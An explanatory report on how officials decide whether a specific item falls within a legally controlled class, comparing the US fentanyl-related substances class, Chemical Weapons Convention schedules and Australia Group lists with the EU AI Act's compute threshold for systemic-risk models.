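# Identifying whether a specific item falls within a controlled class

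## What has to be decided, and by whom

Governments control many goods by listing them in a schedule or annex to a law or treaty. Anyone who wants to make, hold, sell or export a listed item needs permission, or may not do so at all. An individual entry names one item. A class entry describes a group, such as every chemical with a certain structure or every AI model with a certain level of ability, and covers whatever meets the description, including things that did not exist when the drafters wrote it. Legislators therefore do not have to add an entry for each new variant, but someone has to decide whether a particular item belongs to the class, and they cannot do that from its name alone.

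A customs officer who finds a bag of white powder in a parcel at an American international mail facility may be holding a controlled drug that no official has ever named. The U.S. Congress, in the *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025), placed "fentanyl-related substances" in Schedule I, the strictest of the five federal drug schedules. The term covers any substance that differs from fentanyl, a powerful synthetic opioid, by one or more of five kinds of structural change set out in the statute. The Attorney General may publish a list of these substances, but any substance that fits the definition is controlled whether or not it is listed. The class includes thousands of chemicals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025), and nobody knows the effects of many of them.

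Suppose a company has just trained an AI model and wants to sell it in the European Union. The model has 100 billion parameters (the numbers set during training) and learned from 20 trillion tokens (the word-pieces that text is split into). Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, a general-purpose model belongs to the class "with systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities". Recital 111, in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's online edition of the Act, describes these as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. Unlike fentanyl's structure, which will be the same in ten years, this standard changes as models improve, and the most advanced models of 2026 will probably look ordinary by 2028.

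### From detection to an accepted result

Both items go through the same four steps. Someone detects something to examine, someone establishes exactly what it is (identification), someone decides which legal entry, if any, covers it (classification), and then a court, licensing office or treaty body has to accept the result.

The customs officer handles detection for the powder. GAO's *Street Drug Analysis* (2026), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, defines detection as determining that a drug is present and identification as specifying which drug it is. The officer's tools are mostly for detection. Colour tests indicate a group of drugs at best, test strips sometimes react to the wrong chemical, and a portable spectrometer that compares its reading with a stored library may give an inconclusive result if nobody has added the new substance. A positive reading in the mail room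 justifies little more than sending the powder to a laboratory.

A laboratory chemist identifies the substance by screening the sample and then running a confirmatory test. The usual instrument is a gas chromatograph-mass spectrometer, which separates the chemicals in a mixture, breaks each into charged fragments and records the pattern. The chemist compares that pattern with the one from a reference standard, an authenticated sample of a known substance. The instrument cannot always distinguish positional isomers, molecules with the same formula that differ in where one group of atoms is attached. GAO gives the example of para-fluorofentanyl and ortho-fluorofentanyl, two fentanyl relatives that differ only in the position of one fluorine atom. When a regional laboratory of the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) cannot identify a substance, it sends samples and data to the agency's central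 research laboratory.

Classification is easy to overlook because in ordinary casework it takes only a moment: the chemist finds cocaine, and everyone knows that the law covers cocaine. GAO breaks the routine laboratory workflow into six steps, from seizure to written report, and doesn't include classification among them. The need for this step becomes clear when a new substance has to be checked against a class entry. Officials at four state and local laboratories told GAO that federal agencies were slow to respond when a laboratory needed an unknown drug identified or its scheduling confirmed. Officials at another laboratory rely on a statewide working group partly to keep their readings of the drug statutes consistent. Congress excluded from the fentanyl class any substance that already has its own entry, so whoever classifies a substance has to check the named entries first, then go through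 the five structural changes.

Whether a substance is controlled also affects whether it appears in the official report. GAO found that chemists in some areas may detect a substance that federal drug law does not cover, such as the veterinary tranquilizer xylazine, and leave it out.

A criminal court has to accept the identification of the powder. The prosecutor has to prove what the substance is and that the law covers it, the defence may contest either, and a judge or jury decides. A lot of powder never reaches court. Officials at one county laboratory said they have no time to test samples from cases the county will not prosecute.

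In trade, a company that ships a drum of solvent abroad already knows what is in it, so identification takes almost no work and the hard part is classification. In most export control systems, the exporter classifies the product itself (self-classification). A licensing office can disagree, or can issue a classification ruling, an official decision on which entry covers the product. The customs officer sees the paperwork and perhaps the drum, and has to judge whether they match. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments declare their relevant chemicals and plants, and international inspectors check the declarations.

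### Registry numbers, customs codes and the Convention's schedules

Most of these people work from CAS numbers. A CAS number is a registry number that the Chemical Abstracts Service, a division of the American Chemical Society, gives to one specific form of a chemical. It avoids confusion over synonyms, since one chemical can have dozens of names. But Costanzi and Koblentz, a chemist and a biodefence scholar who propose software for checking chemicals against control lists, point out that a version of a molecule with a different isotope has a different number. A list of CAS numbers therefore misses variants that a chemist would call the same substance, and it cannot represent an entry for a whole class of chemicals unless someone writes out every member.

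Customs authorities classify traded goods by Harmonized System (HS) code, mainly for tariffs and statistics. A single code can cover many chemicals, some controlled and some not, so an officer can use a correct code on a customs form to tell roughly what sort of product is in a drum, but usually not whether it needs a licence. Aids written for customs don't always fill this gap. Costanzi and Koblentz note that the World Customs Organization's guide to strategic trade has an annex that lists more than 250 individual chemicals but leaves out the chemical families.

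The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons and has 193 member states, sorts chemicals into three schedules. *Scheduled chemicals and riot control agents* (2024), a guide from the Convention's inspection body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), describes them. Schedule 1 is for chemicals that states have used or developed as weapons, or that pose a comparably high risk, and that have little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 is for chemicals that pose a significant risk and that industry does not make in large commercial quantities, and Schedule 3 is for those it may make in bulk. Each schedule has a part A for toxic chemicals and a part B for precursors, the ingredients used to make them. Schedules 1 and 2 include both individual chemicals and classes of chemicals (the guide calls them families), while every entry in Schedule 3 is a single chemical.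 The schedules determine which chemicals are subject to declaration and inspection, but they do not define what a chemical weapon is. Under the Convention, any toxic chemical or precursor is a chemical weapon, whether or not it is listed, unless someone intends it for a permitted use and holds it in types and quantities that fit that use. For example, phosgene is in Schedule 3, but it is not a chemical weapon when a factory makes it for foams and plastics in quantities that fit that use.

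The OPCW's scientific advisers have warned against relying on CAS numbers alone to decide what the schedules cover. The numbers help with declarations and inspections, but a chemical can belong to a schedule without its number appearing there. One regime can also list a substance by name while another covers it only as a member of a chemical family. The Australia Group, more than 40 countries that coordinate export controls, lists 65 precursors by name. By Costanzi and Koblentz's count, the Convention's schedules cover 40 of the 65, some by name and some only as members of a family.

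### The same steps for an AI model

For the model, identification in the chemist's sense is trivial, because the company knows exactly which file it has trained. But the company may not know what the model can do, and the class depends on that. Systemic-risk models are a capability category, meaning that the law defines them by their abilities. The direct way to find out whether a model belongs is a capability evaluation, a test meant to show what it can do. Such tests can be disputed, and Recital 111 of the AI Act acknowledges that a model's full range of capabilities may become clearer only after release.

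So the Act uses a stand-in. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that went into training a model, and Article 51 presumes high-impact capabilities above 10^25 of them. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre, describe two ways to estimate the figure, from the hardware or from the parameters. The hardware method starts from how many chips ran, for how long and how fast. For the parameter method, a common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token:

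6 × (100 billion parameters) × (20 trillion tokens) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The example model is over the line, by a margin that a modest error in the estimate could erase. (A separate, lower figure helps decide whether something is a general-purpose model in the first place. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines gives 10^23 FLOP, about what developers use to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large dataset.)

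Article 52 assigns the roles. The provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition, or after learning that it will. With the notification, the provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission accepts or rejects the argument, and it can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission has to publish a list of the models in the class. The Court of Justice of the European Union sits above the Commission, and only the Court can interpret the Act authoritatively.

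The European Commission began enforcing the AI Act rules on 2 August 2026, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Its AI Office sent the first formal information requests to model providers on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Office can demand documents and run its own evaluations. However, Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that providers' own criteria still partly determine what counts as "frontier", which would mean that the Office is checking providers against criteria they helped set.

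Unlike a powder, an AI model can also be used to make others. A derived model is a model or system made from another by fine-tuning (further training), distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs) or scaffolding (adding tools and software that let a model work through longer tasks). The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) use compute to classify some of these. A firm that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider in its own right only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For the example model that is 4 × 10^24 FLOP, far more than ordinary fine-tuning needs. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, the count for a distilled model includes the compute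 used for the original, so a small model distilled from a large one is not exempt just because its own training used little compute.

### Two kinds of error

An item can be wrongly included in a controlled class or wrongly excluded from it. Wrong inclusion can lead to a traveller facing a drug charge over a legal powder, or a shipment being held in a warehouse for a licence it never needed. The people harmed by wrong exclusion usually had no part in the decision. Each step of the identification can produce either error. For example, a test strip that reacts to the wrong chemical makes wrong inclusion more likely, while an outdated spectral library makes wrong exclusion more likely.

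The Congressional Research Service notes that critics of the fentanyl class call it overinclusive, because it may include inactive substances, and underinclusive, because it may omit dangerous opioids. Both criticisms are about how Congress defined the class. A chemist who places an inactive substance in the class because it meets the definition has classified it correctly, and any remedy has to come from Congress or the DEA. Flawed definitions and classification mistakes are easy to confuse in argument, because either can lead to a conviction over a harmless substance.

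Legal systems also choose which error to risk, mostly by assigning the burden of proof. In an American criminal trial the prosecution bears it, so doubt about the powder favours the defendant. The provider bears it for an AI model above the compute threshold. If the Commission rejects the provider's arguments, the extra duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold. For a model below the threshold, the Commission has to make the case for designation.

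### Four views and the facts behind them

Views on how to decide whether an item belongs to a controlled class fall into roughly four groups. The most cautious view is that an item should count as controlled only if it matches a named entry and a chemist has compared it with a known sample. The second is that structure alone should determine membership, so that anything built to the described pattern is in the class regardless of what it does. The third is that membership should depend on an item's effects or abilities, because danger is the reason for the control. The fourth, which is more about who decides than how, is that makers and exporters should classify their own goods, since they know them best, and officials should check afterwards.

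Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how many wrong exclusions to accept to avoid one wrongful conviction, but much of it is about facts. If a laboratory can prove a structure without an authentic sample for comparison, the case for requiring one is much weaker. Classifying chemicals by structure works only if their salts, isomers and other variants have a settled status, and if border officers can apply a definition written for chemists. Judging AI models by ability requires evaluations that put the same model in the same category each time, and some way to tell whether a fine-tuned, distilled or scaffolded version still has the original's abilities. Self-classification depends on how often companies get the answer right when a wrong one would save them money. Any international control requires laboratories in poor and rich countries to reach the same result on the same sample.

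## The view that an item must match a named entry and a known sample

Under the most cautious of the four views, an item is controlled only if the law names it and a laboratory shows that it is the same substance as an authenticated sample. This is mostly a working habit of forensic chemists, who dislike naming a substance in a report until they have run a known sample on their own instrument, and of officials who write lists for customs and licensing staff. Few people defend it as a theory. Defence lawyers have a more obvious interest in it, because the prosecution has to prove each match.

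### How a laboratory confirms a drug

Suppose the police send in a bag of powder that they think is cocaine. An analyst weighs and screens it, often with a colour test, to get an idea of what to look for. She then dissolves a little in a solvent and injects it into a gas chromatograph. Heat turns the liquid to vapour, and a stream of gas carries it through a long, thin, coated tube. Some compounds cling to the coating more than others, so the compounds come out at different times. This separation matters more than it used to. A single seized sample may now hold five to eight drugs, according to Kacinko, Logan and Ropero-Miller (2019), in *Best Practices in Novel Psychoactive Substances Testing for Laboratory Practitioners*, a guide for the research arm of the U.S. Department of Justice.

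As each compound leaves the tube, it enters the mass spectrometer, which breaks it up with a beam of electrons. Software then searches a library of stored fragment patterns for likely matches. A match is only a suggestion, because someone else recorded the stored pattern on a different machine.

The analyst therefore runs a reference standard of cocaine on the same instrument with the same settings. If the powder contains cocaine, one of its compounds will come out at the same time as the standard and break into the same fragments. Unrelated compounds sometimes share an exit time or have similar fragments, but rarely both. She also runs a blank of pure solvent to check that residue from an earlier case did not produce the result.

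The Scientific Working Group for the Analysis of Seized Drugs (SWGDRUG) supports the development of minimum standards for this work and approved its current recommendations, Version 8.2, in June 2024. The basic scheme pairs a technique that reveals a molecule's structure, such as mass spectrometry, with at least one other technique. Gas chromatography can be the second technique if the analyst uses its result separately.

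The last step is the report. The San Diego Police Department's *Seized Drug Manual* (2025) requires analysts to document standards, controls and reference materials in the case packet where they apply. A defence expert can use these records to retrace the comparison. American practice is less settled on how to word the report. The *Standard Practice for Reporting Results of the Analysis of Seized Drugs* (2026), from OSAC, the federal body that drafts forensic standards, is still a proposal.

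### What a reference standard is worth

A reference standard is only as reliable as the evidence that it matches its label. Commercial manufacturers and national measurement institutes make these standards. The better ones are certified reference materials, which come with a certificate stating their purity and its uncertainty. The International Forensics Symposium's *New Psychoactive Substances* (2014), a set of slides on Australia's experience, includes certificates for the stimulant pentylone, with a purity of 99.8 ± 1.5%, and for a synthetic cannabinoid, with a purity of 94.5 ± 3.7%. A chemist can still use the less pure cannabinoid because its purity is stated on the certificate.

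Reference materials are expensive. The Australian Federal Police paid about $700,000 to have some 200 of them synthesized and certified, or about $3,500 each, according to the International Forensics Symposium slides.

Comparing a sample with one standard is not always enough. The law may schedule one positional isomer but not another, and a match with the scheduled one then proves little until the chemist has ruled out the others. Kacinko and colleagues recommend either using an instrument that can tell the isomers apart or comparing the sample with standards of every candidate isomer. They concede that a prosecutor could arguably avoid this work by relying on a law against "any analog" of a controlled substance, but they call absolute identification "the preferred approach when new drugs become a source of litigation".

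Accreditation bodies rely on reference standards because an auditor can check which standard a chemist used, who certified it and whether it had expired, but cannot easily assess her judgement. Courts rely on standards for a similar reason. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court held that prosecutors could not prove a substance was cocaine with sworn certificates alone, and that the defendant had a right to question the analyst. An analyst questioned by a defence lawyer is in a stronger position if she can show the chart for the item next to the chart for the standard.

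The same dependence means a problem with the standards can affect every case that relied on them. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Regulator's notification 06-2024* (2024) concerns a quality failure in how British laboratories used certified reference materials to test drivers' blood for drugs. The law sets numerical limits for drug-driving, so an error in a standard's stated concentration could wrongly place a driver above or below the limit.

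### The case for names and samples

Forensic chemists most naturally defend this view by pointing to error rates. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court told federal judges to consider a scientific technique's known or potential error rate before admitting it as evidence. A laboratory can measure that rate if it has authentic samples. Suppose it tests 300 samples that it knows contain no cocaine and gets no false matches. By a common rule of thumb (three divided by the number of trials), it can be 95% confident that the true rate of false matches is below about 1%. To measure missed matches, it must test samples that contain real cocaine, so no laboratory can run this second test for a substance that nobody has a sample of.

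The measured error rate supports this view less than its defenders sometimes suggest, because it covers the instrument and the method but not swapped bags, contaminated benches or mislabelled standards. Still, a partial error rate is better than none, and even a partial rate is harder to produce for a chemist who infers a structure without a known sample.

Defence lawyers put more weight on fair notice, the principle that people should be able to find out what the law forbids before they do it. American courts have long struck down criminal statutes so vague that people "must necessarily guess" at their meaning, in the words of *Connally v. General Construction* (1926). A schedule of names easily meets this standard. A definition by structure may be precise to a chemist, but a small trader or a student ordering laboratory materials may not be able to apply it. It is hard to say how many defendants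 a list of names would help, since street dealers have probably not read the schedules in either form.

Names are also less consistent than the argument assumes. New drugs have no agreed naming system, and Kacinko and colleagues cite a synthetic cannabinoid known as FUB-AMB, AMB-FUBINACA and MMB-FUBINACA. When a name is unfamiliar, they advise finding the chemical structure first and comparing it with those of known substances. So an individual entry controls one structure, and the name is a convenient way to look it up.

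The Australia Group lists precursors individually mostly for convenience. Its *Export Control List* (2025) has 91, each with a name and a CAS number. Costanzi, Koblentz and Cupitt (2023) explain in *Expanding the Australia Group's chemical weapons precursors control list* that chemists helped to write the list, but the people who apply it include export control officers who typically have little chemistry, work under time pressure and are expected to keep trade moving. The three researchers would like the group to add chemical families, but they accept that an officer without chemical training would find it "virtually impossible" to tell from a name or CAS number whether a chemical belongs to a family, at least without matching software. The Chemical Weapons Convention can use families because inspectors and officials who know chemistry interpret its schedules. Individual listing also fits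 the Australia Group's own criteria, set out by the Turkish think tank EDAM (2012), that controls should be effective, practical and reasonably easy to implement, and should not impede normal trade.

If the CAS number on an accurate invoice is on the list, the officer knows that the chemical needs a licence, but a chemical whose number is absent may still be controlled. The Australia Group warns in a technical note that variants of a listed chemical, and mixtures containing it, may have different CAS numbers. The control covers hydrates, isotopically labelled forms and stereoisomers (versions that differ only in their arrangement in space), whatever their name or number. Each of the 91 entries on even this best-known list of individual entries is therefore a very small class.

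Testing only for a known target can also protect trade secrets. During trial inspections before the Convention came into force, company staff worried that a full analysis of their samples would reveal them. Mathews (1993), a chemist at Australia's defence research organisation, described instruments that inspectors could program to respond only to chemicals relevant to the Convention. In one Australian trial, inspectors adapted a handheld vapour detector to respond to a single declared chemical. They used it to confirm that the drums labelled as containing that chemical did contain it and that the other drums did not, without finding out what was in the other drums.

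### A list of named models

An AI version of this approach would be a list of models by name and version. On a pure list of this kind, a model would be controlled because someone had added it, with no definition for it to meet. The European Commission's list under the AI Act, by contrast, records models that meet a general definition.

A name alone would be weak evidence. Anyone with a copy of a model can rename the file, and a company can replace the model behind a product without changing what customers see. The counterpart of the reference standard would be a cryptographic hash of the model's weights (the file of numbers that training produced). A hash function such as SHA-256 calculates a 64-character string from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same string, and the chance that two unrelated files share one is about 1 in 10^77.

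The model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, is a file of about 200 gigabytes. An official with no training in AI could run the program on it and compare the result with the list. A match proves that the file is an exact copy of the listed one. No drug test is nearly as certain, and a file would almost never be wrongly included, provided the listed model belonged on the list.

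The fingerprint check has no tolerance for small changes. If someone changes one parameter out of 100 billion, by an amount too small to affect any answer the model gives, the fingerprint is completely different. Cocaine cut with sugar, by contrast, still matches the cocaine standard, because the instrument separates the two. A model's fingerprint can also change without anyone trying to evade the list. Engineers routinely round a model's weights to fewer digits so that it runs on cheaper hardware, which changes most of the file but usually little of what the model can do. Fine-tuning also produces a new fingerprint. Looser comparisons are possible, such as measuring how similar two sets of weights are, but then someone has to decide how similar is similar enough, which is the kind of judgement the list was supposed to avoid.

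Computing a fingerprint also requires access to the weights, so an outsider cannot do it if a company keeps its model on its own servers and sells only the answers. An inspector who is given a matching file still has to establish that the company is running that model.

### When an item has neither name nor sample

The main objection is that a new item matches neither a named entry nor a known sample, however dangerous it is. According to the International Forensics Symposium slides, one or two new psychoactive substances appeared each month in 2014. A laboratory's ordinary procedures may not cover them. San Diego's manual, for example, covers the typical drugs that make up most of the laboratory's casework, and leaves the analyst to choose suitable tests for anything rare.

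Costanzi and colleagues cite a count of more than two million chemicals covered by the first entry in Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention. At the Australian price, a reference standard for each would cost about $7 billion, and making them would be dangerous. Mathews had already pointed out that some of the treaty's classes cannot be written as short lists, and that chemists had no analytical data for most of the chemicals in them.

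The Australia Group's list of named chemicals also left out one that mattered. When Syria joined the Convention in 2013, it declared 25 tons of a nerve agent precursor that was not on the list but fell under one of the treaty's family entries. Costanzi and colleagues suggest that Syria may have turned to it after struggling to buy a precursor for another agent.

Defenders of named lists reply that the remedy is to update them faster. The Drug Enforcement Administration can control a new drug temporarily, and its order typically takes effect a month after it publishes a notice, as Kacinko and colleagues explain. The order lapses after two years unless the agency acts again, which forces it to look at the evidence. Laboratories can also get samples faster. The Australian police agreed to let the national measurement institute turn seizures of new drugs into reference materials. Some newer mass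 spectrometers record everything in a sample, so a laboratory that later obtains a standard can search its old data for the drug. This helps show when a drug arrived, but a sale that was legal at the time remains legal.

The record on speed is mixed. The month counts from the notice, which comes only after someone has found the drug, identified it and persuaded the agency to act. The Australia Group's list has grown from 54 names in 1993 to 91 now, and 24 of the 37 additions came in one batch. They followed the attempted murder of Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England, in March 2018 with a nerve agent that was not on the Convention's schedules. The Convention's members agreed to add new families in December 2019, and the Australia Group named the 24 precursors soon afterwards, nearly two years after the attack. The Group changed its list after the treaty changed, even though it is a small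 forum of like-minded states and its list is easier to amend. The additions covered only part of the range, and some of the chemicals left out had no CAS number because nobody had ever reported making them.

How much such a delay matters depends on what happens in the meantime. If people can legally sell a new stimulant for a few months, some harm will result, and a legislature might accept that harm to keep the criminal law clear. A delay is much harder to accept for a nerve agent, because the control is meant to prevent the first use.

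An office that keeps a list of controlled AI models could compute and publish a new file's fingerprint the day it received the file, since it would not have to wait for a sample to be synthesized or certified. But anyone who holds the weights can produce an unlisted version even faster, and has no reason to send the office a copy.

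## The view that structure alone should decide

A list of named substances can cover only those that somebody has already made or at least thought of. A rule that controls everything with a certain structural pattern also covers substances that nobody has made yet. On this view, whoever classifies an item should check only whether its structure fits the pattern, even if the item is inert, because the drafters already accounted for danger when they chose the pattern.

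Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, toxicity matters when states decide what to list, but once an entry exists, an inspector needs only a structure to apply it. The Convention's guidelines, reprinted in OPCW's *The "Science for Diplomats" Annex on Chemicals* (2019), let states consider for Schedule 1 a chemical whose structure closely resembles that of a listed one and which "has, or can be expected to have, comparable properties". Before making anything, a company can check a drawing of a molecule against the existing entries and find out whether it would need permission. This answers much of the objection about fair notice, at least for people who employ chemists.

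### How to read a class entry

A typical class entry has a core that every member shares, one or more positions where members may differ, a list of what may go in each position, and sometimes exemptions. Entry 11 in part B of Schedule 2 (2.B.11) is small enough to work through by hand. Its text opens with "N,N-Dialkyl (Me, Et, n-Pr or i-Pr)" and then names the core.

The core is aminoethane-2-ol, a chain of two carbon atoms with a nitrogen atom at one end and an alcohol group at the other. "N,N-dialkyl" means that the nitrogen carries two alkyl groups, which are hydrocarbon branches. The brackets list the alkyl groups that count: methyl (one carbon), ethyl (two), n-propyl (three, attached by the end of the chain) and isopropyl (three, attached by the middle).

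Four choices for each of two positions give 4 × 4 = 16 combinations. But both positions are on the same nitrogen atom, so methyl-ethyl and ethyl-methyl are the same molecule. The 12 combinations with two different groups therefore describe only six molecules, and the four with the same group twice bring the total to ten.

All ten count because of a general note at the head of the schedules. Where an entry gives a list of alkyl groups in brackets, the note brings in "all chemicals possible by all possible combinations" of them, unless the entry explicitly exempts one. Entry 2.B.11 exempts two, the one with two methyl groups and the one with two ethyl groups, which leaves eight:

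| | methyl | ethyl | n-propyl | isopropyl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **methyl** | exempt | covered | covered | covered |
| **ethyl** | | exempt | covered | covered |
| **n-propyl** | | | covered | covered |
| **isopropyl** | | | | covered |

Someone who knows that the dimethyl and diethyl versions are exempt might guess that the version with one of each is exempt too. It isn't, and OPCW uses that very chemical as its example of a member. (The entry also covers the members' protonated salts, the forms they take after picking up a hydrogen ion from an acid.)

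The British Parliament put the combinations rule into national law in the Chemical Weapons Act 1996. The Act's schedule *Scheduled Toxic Chemicals and Precursors* reproduces the Convention's Schedule 1 and includes a note to treat every combination as listed.

Other entries cover too many chemicals to list. Entry 2.B.4 covers chemicals with a phosphorus atom that is bonded to one methyl, ethyl or propyl group and to no other carbon atom. It puts almost no limit on the rest of the molecule. It excludes anything in Schedule 1, so that the stricter schedule takes precedence, and it exempts the pesticide fonofos. A chemist can still check a single structure against this entry quickly.

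Governments have declared only a small part of what such an open-ended entry could cover. Member states declared 2,236 scheduled chemicals between 1997 and the end of 2023, according to the *Handbook on Chemicals* page from NACWC, India's national authority for the Convention.

### The American fentanyl class

The United States first controlled relatives of fentanyl by name, and between 2015 and the start of February 2018 the DEA issued eight temporary orders covering 17 of them. According to the DEA fact sheet *Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025), the agency collected information on at least 492 overdose deaths from a limited number of jurisdictions while reviewing these substances. Each time the agency controlled a substance, manufacturers abroad altered the molecule and shipped a new one, as DEA (2018) complained in the order that changed its approach. Agency officials said that listing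 one new analogue typically took more than a year, according to GAO's *Synthetic Opioids* (2021), a report on the effects of the new policy.

The order of 6 February 2018 put a whole class into Schedule I. The DEA modelled the class definition on one that Britain had used since 1986. A substance belongs if it differs from fentanyl by one or more of five modifications, each to a particular region of the molecule. Any single ring can replace the phenyl ring of the phenethyl group, any aromatic single ring can replace the aniline ring, and any other acyl group can replace the N-propionyl group. The other two modifications add groups from a list of types, such as alkyl, halo and nitro, to the phenethyl group and to the piperidine ring. Because the modifications can be combined and some accept "any" ring, the class contains thousands of substances, compared with eight in 2.B.11.

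The order excluded any substance already listed separately in the schedules, including fentanyl, which doctors prescribe and which stays in the less strict Schedule II. It also excluded anything with an approval or exemption in effect under federal drug law. The permanent statute still excludes separately listed substances, but its list of exclusions does not mention approvals.

The DEA ended the definition with the words "includes, but is not limited to, the following substances" and two blank lines marked "Reserved". It promised to publish the names of substances as it found that they met the definition. *Chemical Names of Previously Controlled Fentanyl Related Substances* (DEA, 2019) named five in April 2019, with the same effective date as the original order. Anyone who sold one of the five in March 2018 was therefore selling a Schedule I drug, 13 months before the government published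 its name. A schedule that only listed names would not have covered that sale.

The temporary order could last three years at most. To make it permanent, the DEA needed a scientific analysis from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) covering eight factors, including a substance's pharmacology and potential for abuse. The DEA requested an analysis of the whole class in February 2020. More than a year later, HHS officials told GAO they were not certain they could complete it, because the class was so large and many of its members had not yet been identified. The analysis depends on having a substance to study, while a structural rule is meant to apply without one.

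Congress can add substances to the schedules without any such analysis. It extended the order several times and then made the class permanent in the HALT Fentanyl Act, signed on 16 July 2025, with the same five modifications. DEA has continued to list substances individually, and in September 2025 it permanently placed seven fentanyl-related substances in Schedule I by name (DEA, 2025). Under the Act, a substance that the agency lists individually leaves the class but remains controlled.

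### What happened to the drug supply

GAO used a DEA database of forensic laboratory reports to compare the two years before the order with the two years after it. Reports of fentanyl analogues without their own entry fell 89%, from 7,058 in 2016 and 2017 to 787 in 2018 and 2019. DEA officials took this as evidence that the class was working.

Much of that drop comes from how the drugs were sorted. Shortly before the order, the DEA had listed 11 analogues by name, so they no longer counted as unlisted. Laboratories reported those 11 drugs 5,065 times in 2018 and 2019. Adding them back gives 5,852 reports and a fall of about 17%. This correction is rough because the earlier figure leaves out reports that came in after a drug got its own entry. Reports of all fentanyl analogues and related compounds, named or not, rose from 28,464 to 43,967.

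The number of new analogues is better evidence for the class. The DEA identified 26 in the 25 months before the order and 12 in the 30 months after it, so the rate fell from about one a month to one every two and a half months. The later analogues were also rarer. Acryl fentanyl, an earlier analogue, appeared in 2,149 reports in 2016 and 2017, more than four times as many as all 12 later ones combined. This is roughly what one would expect if the class removed the reason for inventing variants by making them illegal from the start.

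GAO did not establish that the class caused any of this. It had only two years of data after the order, and prices, police priorities and laboratories' ability to detect the drugs could all have affected the numbers. China had also introduced its own class control in May 2019. DEA officials gave some credit to China's law and to the individual listings, though they considered the American class the main reason for the fall in new analogues. Even if they are right, fewer new analogues would not necessarily mean fewer deaths. In 2018, deaths involving analogues fell while deaths involving fentanyl itself rose, according to federal health data, which suggests that traffickers were shifting to ordinary fentanyl.

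### Members that do no harm

The main objection to a structural rule is that similar molecules don't always have similar effects. Naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, is structurally similar to heroin. In 1985 the DEA temporarily controlled two fentanyl analogues, benzylfentanyl and thenylfentanyl, because they resembled controlled opioids and had appeared on the illicit market. It released both a year later after finding no evidence that they had potential for abuse. When the agency wrote the 2018 definition, it was able to leave out the modifications that produce these two compounds only because someone had already studied them.

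Nobody knows how many other harmless substances are still in the class. By March 2021 HHS had analysed 15 members, and all 15 were active opioids with high potential for abuse. But the DEA had found them through forensic laboratories, and dealers have little reason to keep selling a substance that has no effect. Even if the 15 had been a random sample, up to a fifth of the class (3 ÷ 15) could be harmless by the rule of thumb that laboratories use for error rates.

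Some members of the class may also be useful. The DEA had listed 31 analogues by name that would otherwise have fitted the definition, and five of them are in Schedule II because they have medical uses. One of the five, the surgical painkiller remifentanil, would have started out in Schedule I if the class had been controlled first. Five out of 31 is probably not a fair estimate for the whole class, since drug companies and traffickers had picked out those 31 for a reason, but it does show that the definition covers some good medicines.

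Dealing in 100 grams of a mixture with any detectable amount of a fentanyl analogue carries a minimum sentence of ten years, and the 2025 Act expressly applies such minimums to the class, as the Congressional Research Service explains. Federal prosecutors had used the class in only eight cases by December 2020. Justice Department officials thought it unlikely that anyone would be prosecuted over an inactive substance in the class, but they had no specific guidance on what to do if it happened. Civil rights and criminal justice advocates told GAO of at least three people prosecuted after 2018 for Schedule I offences involving benzylfentanyl. Benzylfentanyl is outside the definition, so if the account is accurate, those prosecutions misapplied the rule. A more careful reading of the statute would have prevented them, but it would not help someone caught with an inactive substance that does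 fit the definition.

HHS officials saw an advantage in including pharmacological activity in the definition, because fewer harmless substances would be controlled and later need to be removed. The DEA had decided against this because nobody would know whether a new substance was controlled until someone had tested it. Which approach one prefers depends largely on how common harmless substances are in the class.

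Supporters of the class mostly answer that the government should control the whole class first and then release harmless members quickly. In 2019 a working group of federal agencies, including the DEA and HHS, recommended class-wide control together with a shorter process for removing substances from control. HHS would assess four factors instead of eight. The DEA would then have 90 days to act on a substance with no potential for abuse, and 180 days on one with low potential.

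The existing route out of Schedule I has a poor record. As of 2021, the DEA had never removed a substance for low abuse potential after listing it through the ordinary administrative process. It had released only temporarily controlled substances, such as TFMPP, which it listed in September 2002 and released in March 2004. The HALT Fentanyl Act contains no faster route, although several rival bills included one. One of those bills, the SAFE Act, would also have allowed resentencing for people convicted over a substance that the government later released or moved to a lower schedule.

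Congress did adopt much of what the working group proposed on research. Under the text it adopted, a scientist who already holds a research registration for Schedule I or II drugs and has certain federal funding can start work on another Schedule I substance 30 days after notifying the government. This matters because the government can release a substance from the class only if someone has tested it, and few people are doing the testing. DEA counted 38 researchers registered to study the class in July 2025. In 2020 there were 27, and about half of them were studying how to detect the drugs rather than what they do. Because the class contains thousands of substances, a faster way to remove substances from it would probably help the developer of a promising medicine, who will pay for the studies, much more than a defendant whose powder is inert.

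### Two countries, two boundaries

A structural definition classifies a substance the same way everywhere only if every country uses the same text. The Convention's members share one set of schedules, but each country has defined the fentanyl class itself. China's definition, in force since 1 May 2019, uses four structural relationships, while the American one uses five. Even so, American officials told GAO that China's definition is slightly broader and takes in some precursors. A chemist who has correctly classified a substance under one country's definition therefore has to check it separately against the other's.

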